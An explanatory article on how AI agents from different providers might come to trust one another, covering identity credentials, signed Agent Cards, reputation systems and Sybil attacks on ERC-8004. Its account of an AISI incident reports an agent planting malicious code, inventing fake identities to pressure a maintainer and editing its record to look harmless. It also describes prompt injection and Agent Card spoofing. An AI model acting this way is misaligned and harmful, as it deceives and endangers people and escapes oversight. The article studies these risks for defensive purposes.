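# How people and AI agents come to trust AI systems from different providers

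## What trust means when the systems come from different makers

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, memory and tools so that it can do things such as search a shop, send a message or pay a bill. Some agents now deal with agents built by other companies, and one side often cannot tell which model the other is using. Researchers in management, economics and engineering have long studied how far one party should depend on another, and most of the vocabulary for trust between AI systems from different makers comes from their work.

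Suppose a person asks a shopping agent to buy a refurbished laptop for under $700. The agent runs on a model from one provider, meaning the company or group that develops a model or serves it to others. A seller's agent quotes $640 with delivery in three days and asks for a nonrefundable $100 deposit. The message doesn't show which model wrote it, and the shopping agent has to decide whether to pay the deposit.

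### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Trust is the willingness to depend on another party when it could fail or let you down. This definition stays close to the one in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which describes trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Something of value has to be at risk, so a shopping agent could pay a deposit without trusting anyone if the deposit were refundable on demand.

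Mayer and colleagues also limit the term to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Whether software meets this condition is open to argument. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, hold that one can rely on a simple machine, but that trusting an agent involves some assumption about its motives or integrity. A convention from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, avoids most of the difficulty. When they write that an agent plans, they mean only that its outputs are the sort one would associate with planning in a human. On the same reading, to say that an agent trusts means only that it makes the choices a trusting person would make, and implies nothing about feelings.

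Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a party deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of such qualities to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. The seller's agent shows it by reading the stock database correctly and working out the right delivery date. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, such as honouring a quote after giving it. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trusting party apart from any profit motive. The seller's agent can offer little of this because it works for the seller.

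Engineers met a version of this problem earlier, with autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed that research and matched the three human qualities with three kinds of information about a machine: its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). An autopilot is meant to help the pilot who uses it, but a seller's agent is meant to help the seller, so a buyer who understands the agent's purpose may have more reason for caution. The buyer therefore has to rely mostly on information about performance and process.

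Reliance is the observable act of using a party's work without redoing or checking it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and factors such as lack of time or the effort of switching the automation on can affect whether trust leads to reliance. According to Mayer and colleagues, a party acts on its trust if that trust is greater than the risk it perceives. The same shopping agent, with the same opinion of the same seller, might therefore order a $15 cable at once but hesitate over a laptop.

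Calibrated trust matches how reliable a party is at the task, given the harm an error would cause and the effort of checking. Lee and See call trust that exceeds reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Good calibration also depends on what Lee and See call resolution, which is whether a person's trust changes enough when the machine's capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right time. For example, a seller's agent may be reliable on prices but poor on delivery dates, and it may become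 worse at both when its operator installs a new model.

In the laptop case, these properties can easily occur separately. The seller's agent may be trustworthy, quoting accurately every time, and still lose the sale because the shopping agent does not trust sellers it cannot identify. If the shopping agent readily pays for a laptop that was never in stock, it has trusted an untrustworthy seller. It may also be willing to accept a quote but not rely on it, because its owner requires an independent price check for anything above $500. It is just as ordinary for the agent to rely on a seller it does not trust, because only one seller has the laptop and the owner leaves tomorrow. Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate with those they do not trust, along with outside controls that would punish a cheat. A buyer can also be well calibrated while having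 very little trust. If a quarter of the seller's delivery dates turn out wrong, a buyer who discounts them accordingly is well calibrated.

It follows that an accepted quote is weak evidence of trust when one knows nothing else about the situation.

### What an agent consists of, and what makes a population mixed

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model with two layers of software around it, the harness and the scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the model's output into an action, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. The harness may also stop the loop at certain points until a person approves. The scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and access to other services. A full description must also include the instructions, which set the goal and the limits, and the operator, the person or organisation that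 runs the agent and should answer for what it does.

Even if the seller's agent runs on the same model as the shopping agent, the two will behave differently. The shopping agent has instructions to find a low price and can see its owner's calendar, while the seller's agent has instructions to clear stock and can see a warehouse database. Reid and colleagues count each running copy of a model as a separate agent because it has its own context. For example, a copy with a note in memory about a bad purchase from this seller last week has a reason to refuse that a fresh copy lacks. Language models are also sensitive to small changes in the wording of their input, which includes whatever the other side sends. Hu and Rong point to prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a text so that the model follows them against its operator's wishes, and a seller's quote can contain such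 instructions.

A shared model still matters. Reid and colleagues observe that when an operator starts many copies from one specification, the same flaw recurs in all of them and they can fail together, which independently minded employees would be unlikely to do. A model's name may therefore be useful for predicting faults its copies share, but much less useful for predicting how a particular agent will act with its own tools and orders.

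Providers release their models in families, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Alibaba's Qwen. A mixed population is a group of interacting agents that run on models from more than one family or provider. The group may also include people. The definition depends on the models rather than on who operates the agents, so one company that runs Claude and Qwen agents side by side has a mixed population, while two rival firms whose agents all run on the same GPT model do not. In some customer-service systems, a router agent passes the customer's query to a specialist agent, and the customer may not notice the change.

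It is less certain how common such encounters are. Reid and colleagues consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately. Agents that face the public mostly do narrow, closely guarded jobs. Consumers are less cautious, since no compliance department has to approve what they install, and their agents have started to use those public-facing services as customers, as in the laptop purchase. The consultation was small, though, and Reid and colleagues present it as a snapshot of a fast-moving market.

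### The trust game

Economists measure one party's willingness to depend on another with a standard experiment, now usually called the trust game. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced it as an investment game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Two players each start with $10. The first player may send any part of that sum to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to return, if anything.

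If the first player sends *s* dollars and the second returns *r*, the first ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the second with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. Their total is 20 + 2*s*, so every dollar sent adds two to it. Both gain whenever *r* is between *s* and 3*s*. If the first player sends the full $10, for example, the second holds $40, and both gain if the second returns more than $10 and less than $30. But the second player doesn't have to return anything. A second player who cares only about money keeps it all, a first player who foresees this sends nothing, and each ends with $10 when they could have shared $40. People do not generally play that way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that 30 of 32 first players in the original sessions sent something.

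The game is designed so that the players meet once and stay anonymous, which leaves no reputation to protect, no contract and no threat of punishment. The first player can rely only on a general expectation about strangers. Mayer and colleagues call this the propensity to trust, and in their model it matters most before any information about the other party is available. The shopping agent is in nearly the same position when it receives the quote, except that it can ask for more information.

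The sum sent measures only behaviour. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, it shows that the player took a risk, but researchers have to infer the willingness behind it. A first player may send $5 out of trust, out of generosity, or because $5 seems little to pay to find out what happens.

### Six bases for trust between agents

Hu and Rong distinguish six bases on which one agent might trust another. They studied the protocols, or shared technical rules, that agents use to find one another, exchange messages and pay. They looked mainly at Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) from Google, PayPal and others, and ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain with public registries for agents' identities, ratings and checks.

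| Basis | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party, that vouches for identity or ability | The certificate by which a browser recognises a bank's website |
| Claim | The agent's own description of itself, without outside confirmation | The AgentCard, a profile that each agent publishes under A2A |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did or which program ran | An attestation, that is, a signed statement, often from hardware, that a particular program is running |
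| Stake | Money that a party forfeits if it breaks the rules | The collateral that checkers put up under ERC-8004 before they re-run an agent's task |
| Reputation | Reports of past conduct from others | Seller ratings on a shopping site |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what an agent can do | AP2's separation of roles, which keeps sensitive payment details out of the agent's hands |

So far the seller's agent has offered only a claim. Claims are quick and easy to make, and Hu and Rong consider them necessary for finding a partner, but a dishonest operator can write anything in a profile, and a model may describe skills it does not have. The stronger bases also have gaps. A credential can remain valid after its holder stops behaving well, and a proof can establish that a program ran exactly as stated even if what it did was harmful. Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis is enough and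 that agents should combine several, with proof and stake for actions that could do serious damage. They base this conclusion on an analysis of the protocols and earlier literature, and did not run an experiment to compare the six bases.

Arguments about whether to trust someone else's agent often rely mainly on the agent's origin or its record. If trust depends on origin, a shopping agent should find out who runs the seller's agent and who made its model. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) discusses credentials that would name an agent's owner or developer, its model version and its main training data. Trust by record depends on past conduct. On this view, a seller's agent that has made a thousand honest deliveries deserves to be trusted with a deposit, whatever model it uses.

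The remaining view bases trust on checks and limits. The shopping agent verifies the quote, or pays through a service that holds the deposit until the laptop arrives, so it matters much less who the other party is. Proof and constraint belong here, and probably stake as well, since nobody can forfeit a bond until someone has established a fault. Whether this still counts as trust is debatable. Hu and Rong call constraint a substitute for trust, and Mayer and colleagues would describe a fully protected purchase as cooperation without trust. They also argued that strong controls can keep trust from developing, because observers attribute good conduct to the controls.

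Reid and colleagues argue that the basis for trust depends on the setting. Where one organisation governs every agent, they say trust rests on provenance. Between organisations that have signed up to common rules, the shared framework mediates trust. On the open internet, where nobody governs both sides, they describe trust as either verified or absent. The shopping agent and the seller's agent may meet in the second setting or the third, depending on whether they deal through a marketplace.

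## The view that trust should rest on who made and runs the system

Basing trust on who made and runs a system is attractive mainly because it doesn't require earlier dealings with that system. The shopping agent, for example, has never dealt with the seller that quoted $640 for the laptop. Suppose it learns that a registered electronics retailer runs the seller's agent, on a model from a well-known developer. The shopping agent can now look up the tests that the developer published. Its owner has a company to pursue if the laptop never arrives, and somebody to contact if the seller's agent keeps quoting wrong prices.

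### What origin can tell a stranger

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI has argued for this kind of information in two papers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems identifiers like those already used for aircraft and consumer products. An aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance and incident history, and a product's serial number helps the maker recall it and helps establish who is liable. An AI system's ID would contain a unique string and attributes such as documentation of the model, certificates, past incidents and links to any agents the system has started.

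Each instance, roughly one chat session or one running agent, would have its own ID, because copies of the same model can behave differently. All instances of a system would share part of the ID, so a buyer could find the information that applies to every copy. If the developer's tests show that a model is easily misled by planted instructions, the shopping agent has reason to be careful with any seller that uses it, even one that nobody has tested.

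Another benefit is that someone can be held liable. Nobody can usefully sue or dismiss an agent, so a person or company has to answer for it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term identity binding for authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to ridesharing, where identity checks on drivers reassure passengers who would otherwise stay away.

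Suppose, for example, that a buyer loses one in ten $100 deposits, or $10 per deposit on average. If the buyer can identify the seller and recover the money in four out of five of those cases, the average loss falls to $2, even though the seller is no more honest. A seller who expects claims may also take more care, which would reduce the loss further.

A known operator can also correct faults. In one scenario in *IDs for AI Systems*, an agent malfunctions, spams discussion forums and overloads other services. Each service can block the agent, but it can move on to the next one. If the agent carries an ID, the services can all report the same instance to its deployer (the organisation that runs it for the user), which can shut it down. In another scenario, about scam phone calls, Chan and colleagues accept that IDs might only save time, because the police could probably trace the agents through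 internet addresses anyway.

These benefits come from the developer and the operator, which are often different companies. The developer tested the model and can retrain it, while the operator wrote the agent's instructions and takes the deposit. A buyer whose laptop never arrives needs to find the operator, and the developer's name is of little help. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other, and several of the signals below concern only the operator.

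*IDs for AI Systems* gives four conditions for trusting an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, it must come from its claimed author, it must belong to the instance that presents it, and the receiver must trust the author. Existing cryptography can help with the first three. The paper does not address the fourth, or whether the author's information is correct. Such information can become outdated. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its tests.

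### Asking the model

The shopping agent could ask the seller's agent which model it runs on. An informal online survey, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, tested this on 102 models. The tester sent each model 32 different prompts through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. The prompts included "What is your name?" and "Introduce yourself", Chinese translations of such questions, greetings such as "hi", and a question that gave the model's name and asked whether it was that model. The tester repeated some prompts, making 56 calls per model in total. The models received no system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from an operator. The tester excluded 25 other models because every available host added its own hidden instructions.

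Of the 102 models, 38 identified themselves as a different model at least once without a leading question (the survey's introduction gives 36). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of cases, Kimi K2.5 in 39% and DeepSeek V3 in 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only in Chinese, identifying itself as ChatGPT on one prompt and as a DeepSeek model on another. The software also searched for names in the models' reasoning traces, the working text that some models produce before an answer. A trading partner would not normally see that text, so the figures may overstate what a partner would encounter.

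A later repeat tested 190 models on eight short questions in eight languages, with five answers to each. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but wrong names made up only about 8% of all answers, and less than 1% for the median model. The share of models that err at least once depends heavily on how many times each is asked, so the increase from 37% to 60% does not show that models became worse at this. If a model errs in 1% of its answers, and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one error is 43% in 56 answers and 96% in 320. The share of wrong answers is more useful to a buyer who asks once.

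A model that names the wrong maker is not necessarily lying, because it can produce the right name only if its training or instructions supplied it. In one exchange, Kimi K2.5 responded that it could not inspect its own code or weights. The training text of recent models contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, and a model that has learned to write like an assistant may introduce itself the same way.

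Another possible cause is that a developer trained its model on a competitor's outputs. The survey mentions that Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and MiniMax of doing this with Claude on a large scale. A wrong name doesn't prove this, though. As one commenter on the survey pointed out, some models whose training text predates ChatGPT claim to be Siri or Alexa if nobody has given them a name. The later repeat suggests that the causes differ between models. When the Kimi K2 models gave a wrong name, it was almost always Claude, while another model wrongly claimed more than a dozen identities.

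A correct name is weak evidence too. The 25 exclusions show that hosts add text that a model's user never sees. An operator could use such text to make a cheap model introduce itself as an expensive one, or to give the agent a shop's brand name for ordinary reasons. In all these cases, only the operator vouches for the answer.

### Agent Cards, with and without a signature

Agents that use Google's A2A protocol publish a more formal self-description, the Agent Card. The operator puts the card in a file at a fixed address on its own website, and other agents fetch it before they send any work. Google released the protocol in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), Microsoft and Amazon have built the protocol into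 their cloud services.

Google Cloud lists the fields of a card in an earlier version of the format. They include the agent's name, description, web address, provider, version, skills and security requirements, with room for signatures, but there is no field for the underlying model. The provider is the organisation that offers the agent, which need not be the model's developer. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, explains that A2A does not describe what the other side's agent calls inside its own process. The seller could therefore fill in its card honestly without telling the shopping agent anything about the model.

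Trust in an unsigned card depends entirely on who published it. A shopping agent has some assurance about where the card came from if it already knows the retailer's website and fetches the card from there over an encrypted connection, but very little if a stranger gave it the address. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which other agents send their work. An attacker can also hide instructions in the card's description, because the receiving agent usually passes that text to its own model.

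A signature makes it harder to pass off an altered copy of a card. The operator holds a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone can read. To sign the card, it first puts the entries in a fixed order with fixed spacing, so that copies with the same content are identical character for character. It then uses the private key to compute a signature from this text. The shopping agent puts the card it received into the same form, obtains the public key and checks whether the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has changed the card, even if they changed only the web address.

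A valid signature thus proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, but not who that somebody is. The Linux Foundation's announcement says signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification", which a signature alone cannot do. Ghumare is more careful: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity". A signature can include the web address of the key needed to check it, so an impostor can write a card, sign it with its own key and point to that key. The card will pass the check unless the shopping agent accepts only keys that it already connects with a known organisation.

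After signing, the retailer can also replace the model behind the same web address, or tell the agent to push sales harder, and the signature stays valid because the card has not changed. Even the limited protection that signatures give is optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents, explains that the server has to turn on signing and the client has to turn on verification, independently of each other.

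### Identifiers and credentials from third parties

A web address can change hands, and an agent may work from several. Some designs therefore give each agent a decentralized identifier (DID), a unique string that leads to a short document. In principle, no single authority issues all the identifiers. The agent shows that an identifier belongs to it with the matching private key. A draft standard at the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, applies a similar test to Agent Cards, so that a copied card is useless to anyone without the key.

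This lets the shopping agent infer that a seller who returns next month with the same identifier is probably backed by the same key holder, unless somebody has stolen or borrowed the key. But *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) points out that the document contains no attributes of the agent's identity, so at the first meeting the buyer learns almost nothing from the identifier about who the seller is. The model and the instructions can also change while the key stays the same. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, notes that an agent may act quite differently on two occasions when given the same prompt, so nobody can reliably recognise it by its behaviour instead of by its key.

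The buyer needs someone else to vouch for anything about the agent beyond its continuity. In a credential scheme, an issuer checks a claim about the agent and signs it, the agent's side keeps the signed credential, and the buyer checks the signature with the issuer's public key. The issuer might confirm that a registered retailer owns the agent, or confirm a test result. In an example from *AgentDID* (2026), a credential lists an agent's overall score on a set of standard tasks as 0.785 out of 1, with 0.75 for online shopping and 0.82 for planning.

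*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for a protocol between agents, combines an identity with a limit on what the agent may do. A central registry signs an identity card of this form:

AIC = Sign(DID ∥ K ∥ S)

The sign ∥ joins the items in order into a single text. DID is an identifier derived from the agent's developer, its code package and the setting in which it runs. K is the agent's public key, and S is the largest set of permissions it may use. If somebody altered S to let a seller's agent take payments, the registry's signature would no longer match. Because the identifier depends partly on the code package, this design also records more about what the agent consists of than a signed Agent Card does. However, the card is still only a statement about the code, and the signature does not show which code is currently answering the buyer.

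A valid credential proves that the issuer made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, so its value depends on how careful the issuer is. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe (later TrustARC), which certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out none of the checks it claimed to make. They also cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can arise because a dubious site has more to gain from a cheap seal than a site that people already trust. A similar seal for agents could be worse than none if it led buyers to relax their other precautions.

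Even a careful issuer examines an agent at one time and for one purpose. A good score for online shopping doesn't show that a particular laptop is in stock. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes identity credentials, which establish who is acting and with what authority, from claims about reliability, which need a separate document. Credentials also go out of date. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes registries that list revoked credentials, which a buyer can check before paying, but somebody still has to notice that the agent has changed and tell the registry.

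*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes to close part of this gap with an identity document that names the model and its web interface and supplies the data others need to check outputs against that description. The buyer then no longer has to take the seller's word about the model. But trust now rests on that check as well as on who made and runs the system, and detecting a substituted model is a separate problem.

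Making agents easier to identify has drawbacks for the people behind them. Chan and his co-authors warn in both papers that logs and leaked records could expose users, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that less anonymity could hinder whistleblowing. An advertiser could also follow one agent across many sites and learn its owner's tastes. To reduce these risks, an intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for a good reason, such as legal action, and a credential could confirm a single fact, such as that the owner is an adult, without revealing anything else. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and would let agents without an ID keep some access to services.

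### One owner, a federation and the open internet

How much of this apparatus an agent needs depends on who governs the agent it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues' three settings are tiers, ranked by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents are certain to share.

When a single owner selects the model, writes the instructions and can stop the whole system, that owner both knows where the agents came from and controls them. Provenance can therefore be a strong basis for trust. Even then, an error by one agent can spread to the others, and an organisation that buys its agents from a specialist supplier also has to know something about that supplier.

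In a federation, each organisation governs only its own agents, under rules that all have accepted. If the shopping agent meets the seller in a federated marketplace, it doesn't have to investigate the retailer from scratch, because the marketplace can set and enforce conditions for entry. The shopping agent's trust is then largely in the marketplace. The retailer still has its own interests, and its agent may remain opaque to everyone else.

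On the open internet there may be nobody to vouch for the seller, and Reid and colleagues make distrust the default, requiring each interaction to be contained and verified. They allow that participants could voluntarily adopt common standards and build public infrastructure, such as identity registries. A system's origin can therefore still be a basis for trust on the open internet, provided that somebody has verified it.

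This complicates the view that trust should rest on origin. Origin is most informative where one owner already has the information and the power to act on it. Strangers on the open internet need credentials most, but they have the fewest common institutions to issue them or to compensate a victim. The three tiers come from an analysis of how governance works and from consultations with industry, so they show where each basis for trust is available but do not measure how well it performs. Chan and his co-authors could fairly reply that websites faced the same problem. No central authority forced sites to encrypt their connections, but pressure from browsers and search engines gradually made encryption the norm.

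### A case of false identity

In July 2026 an agent invented several people on the open internet, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

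In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless and considered using a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

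AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. It can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent's outputs reflected a belief that the situation was fictional. Still, the case shows that an agent can produce false identities and use them on a real person without being instructed to deceive.

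For supporters of identity binding, the case illustrates the problem well. The agent could create the accounts with little effort, and their apparent agreement could have suggested that several independent people had looked at the code. This would have been much harder if the platform had required each account to be linked to a verified person or organisation. Having a responsible operator also helped afterwards. AISI's security staff stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic, and AISI later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

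However, the code would have been just as malicious if the maintainer had known from the start who made the model and who operated it. The model came from a leading developer, and the operator was a government institute whose purpose is to make AI safer. Few agents could have better credentials. Knowing the model's name would not have shown the maintainer that the filters were off, and knowing the operator's name might well have made the maintainer less suspicious.

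## The view that trust should rest on a record of conduct

The maintainer in AISI's case could have known who ran the agent without knowing what it would do. Supporters of reputation prefer to predict an agent's conduct from what others report about its past. If 200 buyers have paid deposits to the same seller's agent and 196 of them received their laptops, the shopping agent can estimate its own risk at about 2%, or an average loss of $2 on a $100 deposit, without knowing who made the model.

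### What a good record is worth

A record is most useful when the work is hard to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses how an agent should decide whether to delegate a task. The agent can accept a mathematical proof from anybody because proofs are easy to verify. For open-ended research, which is hard to verify, it needs either a partner it trusts highly or expensive oversight. Often it can also do the work itself or use a helper whose abilities it already knows, and each option has its own drawbacks.

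Suppose a market report costs $50 to check properly and an undetected error costs $400. If strangers get one report in five wrong, skipping the check loses $80 on average, so the check is worth paying for. If a partner's record shows one error in twenty reports, skipping the check loses only $20 on average, so the buyer saves $30 by accepting the report unchecked.

A record also gives the seller a reason to behave well. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) rejects reputation as a way to govern agents but describes how it works among people. Sellers with strong histories on eBay can charge more, and a driver whose rating falls too low can lose access to Uber. If a good record lets the laptop seller earn $20 more per sale than a newcomer, and it expects ten more sales, the record is worth $200. Stealing a $100 deposit would then lose the seller more than it gained, provided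 the theft ruined the record. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade over blockchains, would let agents use their reputation as collateral in financial transactions.

Reputation can support cooperation between parties that never meet twice. Hu and colleagues cite a model by the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which one player can pay a cost *c* to give another a benefit *b*. Players help those who have helped others, and this pattern can last only if

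*q* > *c*/*b*

where *q* is the probability of knowing the other player's reputation. If help costs $1 and is worth $4 to the recipient, for example, players must know one another's reputations more than a quarter of the time. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), later work has found that reputation can also stabilise cooperation when information is incomplete and feedback is noisy.

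These incentives weaken if the seller can easily start again. If it can open a new account for a few cents and rebuild its standing within two sales, it loses only about $40 in earnings by cheating, so it gains by keeping the $100. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of this choice, concludes that reputation alone may not deter misconduct when identities are cheap to replace. Exclusion from a market, legal liability or a high cost of re-entry can restore some of the deterrent, even if nobody knows the offender's real name.

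### Separate records for separate jobs

A single score hides what an agent was good at. *The Agent Economy* therefore proposes a separate reputation for each type of task, since an agent that reviews code well may write poor fiction. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, add that a record should state how strongly somebody verified each result. In their design, every completed job leaves an entry of this form:

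*e* = ⟨agent, task, regime, outcome, strength, timestamp, integrity⟩

The regime describes what the verifier examined and how. Strength is that method's rank, based on how informative it is and how hard it is to fool. Static analysis (software that inspects code without running it) ranks below automated tests, which rank below an expert's attempt to break the code. The integrity field records later disputes, reversals and penalties. The system collects these entries on a separate card for each kind of work and gives more weight to recent and strongly verified results.

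Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with two invented agents competing to audit a financial program that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Agent β has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but human experts reviewed its 30 security audits and judged 85% of them successful. α would probably rank higher on a single score. The proposed system leaves out the debugging and ranks β higher, while α can either put up more collateral or build a record on less important audits. Agents with better records also get more access to data and tools.

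Thirty audits is still a small sample. Even if β's true success rate never changes, a 95% confidence interval around the observed 85% would run from about 68% to 94%. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the framework, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to measure the strength of a verification method. An agent could learn to pass familiar tests without being competent, or a verifier could collude with it. The researchers suggest newly generated tests and randomly assigned verifiers as defences.

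Some of these ideas have reached practice. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a system that combines ratings based on fixed criteria. It calculates scores with a Beta model, a statistical method that starts each agent at a neutral score and adjusts it gradually as ratings arrive. If the starting score counts as one good and one bad rating, an agent with eight good and two bad ratings scores (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, and one more bad rating lowers this to 0.69. Ratings count for less as they age. A field study of 5,000 agents found that the criteria distinguished between agents, but this does not show that a high score predicts good conduct later.

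### How ERC-8004 records a rating

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard that Hu and Rong examined, is the largest public trial of reputation for agents so far. It has run on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. Its records are stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, so a marketplace cannot quietly delete bad reviews.

A seller first registers its agent in the Identity Registry, a program on the blockchain that gives the agent a number and issues a token to the owner's wallet. The token links to a registration file, stored elsewhere, with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. The owner can leave the link empty and add it later. The owner can also transfer the token to somebody else, and since ratings are attached to the agent's number, a buyer of the token would apparently acquire the previous owner's record too.

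Customers leave feedback in the Reputation Registry. Each entry has six parts:

*f* = (*a*, *c*, *v*, *d*, *t*₁, *t*₂)

Here *a* is the agent, *c* is the reviewer's address, *v* is the score written as a whole number, and *d* is how many of its digits fall after the decimal point, so *v* = 875 and *d* = 1 give a score of 87.5. The reviewer uses two free-text tags, *t*₁ and *t*₂, to describe what the number measures, such as uptime. Reviewers can choose to link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. They can also revoke their own feedback, although the entry stays visible. Anyone can respond to feedback.

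The registry accepts ratings from anyone except the agent's owner and the operators the owner has authorised, and it does not require evidence that the reviewer has used the agent. An owner can therefore review its own agent from a new wallet.

The standard also has a Validation Registry for independent checks, such as repeating the work or obtaining a hardware attestation. The registry was not yet running on the main networks by mid-May 2026, so buyers had only identities and ratings.

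The Reputation Registry does not calculate an official score either. The shopping agent's software specifies which reviewers to include when it requests an average rating, and it can limit the request to one tag. The standard warns that an average over all reviewers is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many fake identities to distort a rating. It leaves judging reviewers' credibility to outside services.

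### What happened when people used it

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback entries.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
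| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BSC. The study's abstract refers to live service endpoints, but the shares in the table count services that the files declare, so the number of agents that answered requests may have been lower.

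Ratings also had no common scale. Some reviewers used 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same tag, and hundreds of entries on Base recorded revenue in dollars. An average of these numbers has no clear meaning even if every reviewer is honest.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing where reviewers' wallets got their first funds. A new wallet normally needs some of the network's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers identified the first sender for each reviewer's wallet, then that sender's own first funder. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, even across different blockchains, and flagged everyone in such a group.

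This method can flag honest reviewers, because two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange may have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues do not report excluding exchange wallets, and they give no false-positive rate. The method can also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source. The BSC percentage is based on only 76 reviewers, of whom the method flagged 45.

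The behaviour of the largest groups is more convincing evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 entries, about three-quarters of all feedback on that blockchain, and 73% of those entries gave a score of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain). Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterwards. The main count excludes funders that are contracts, so this case is additional evidence.

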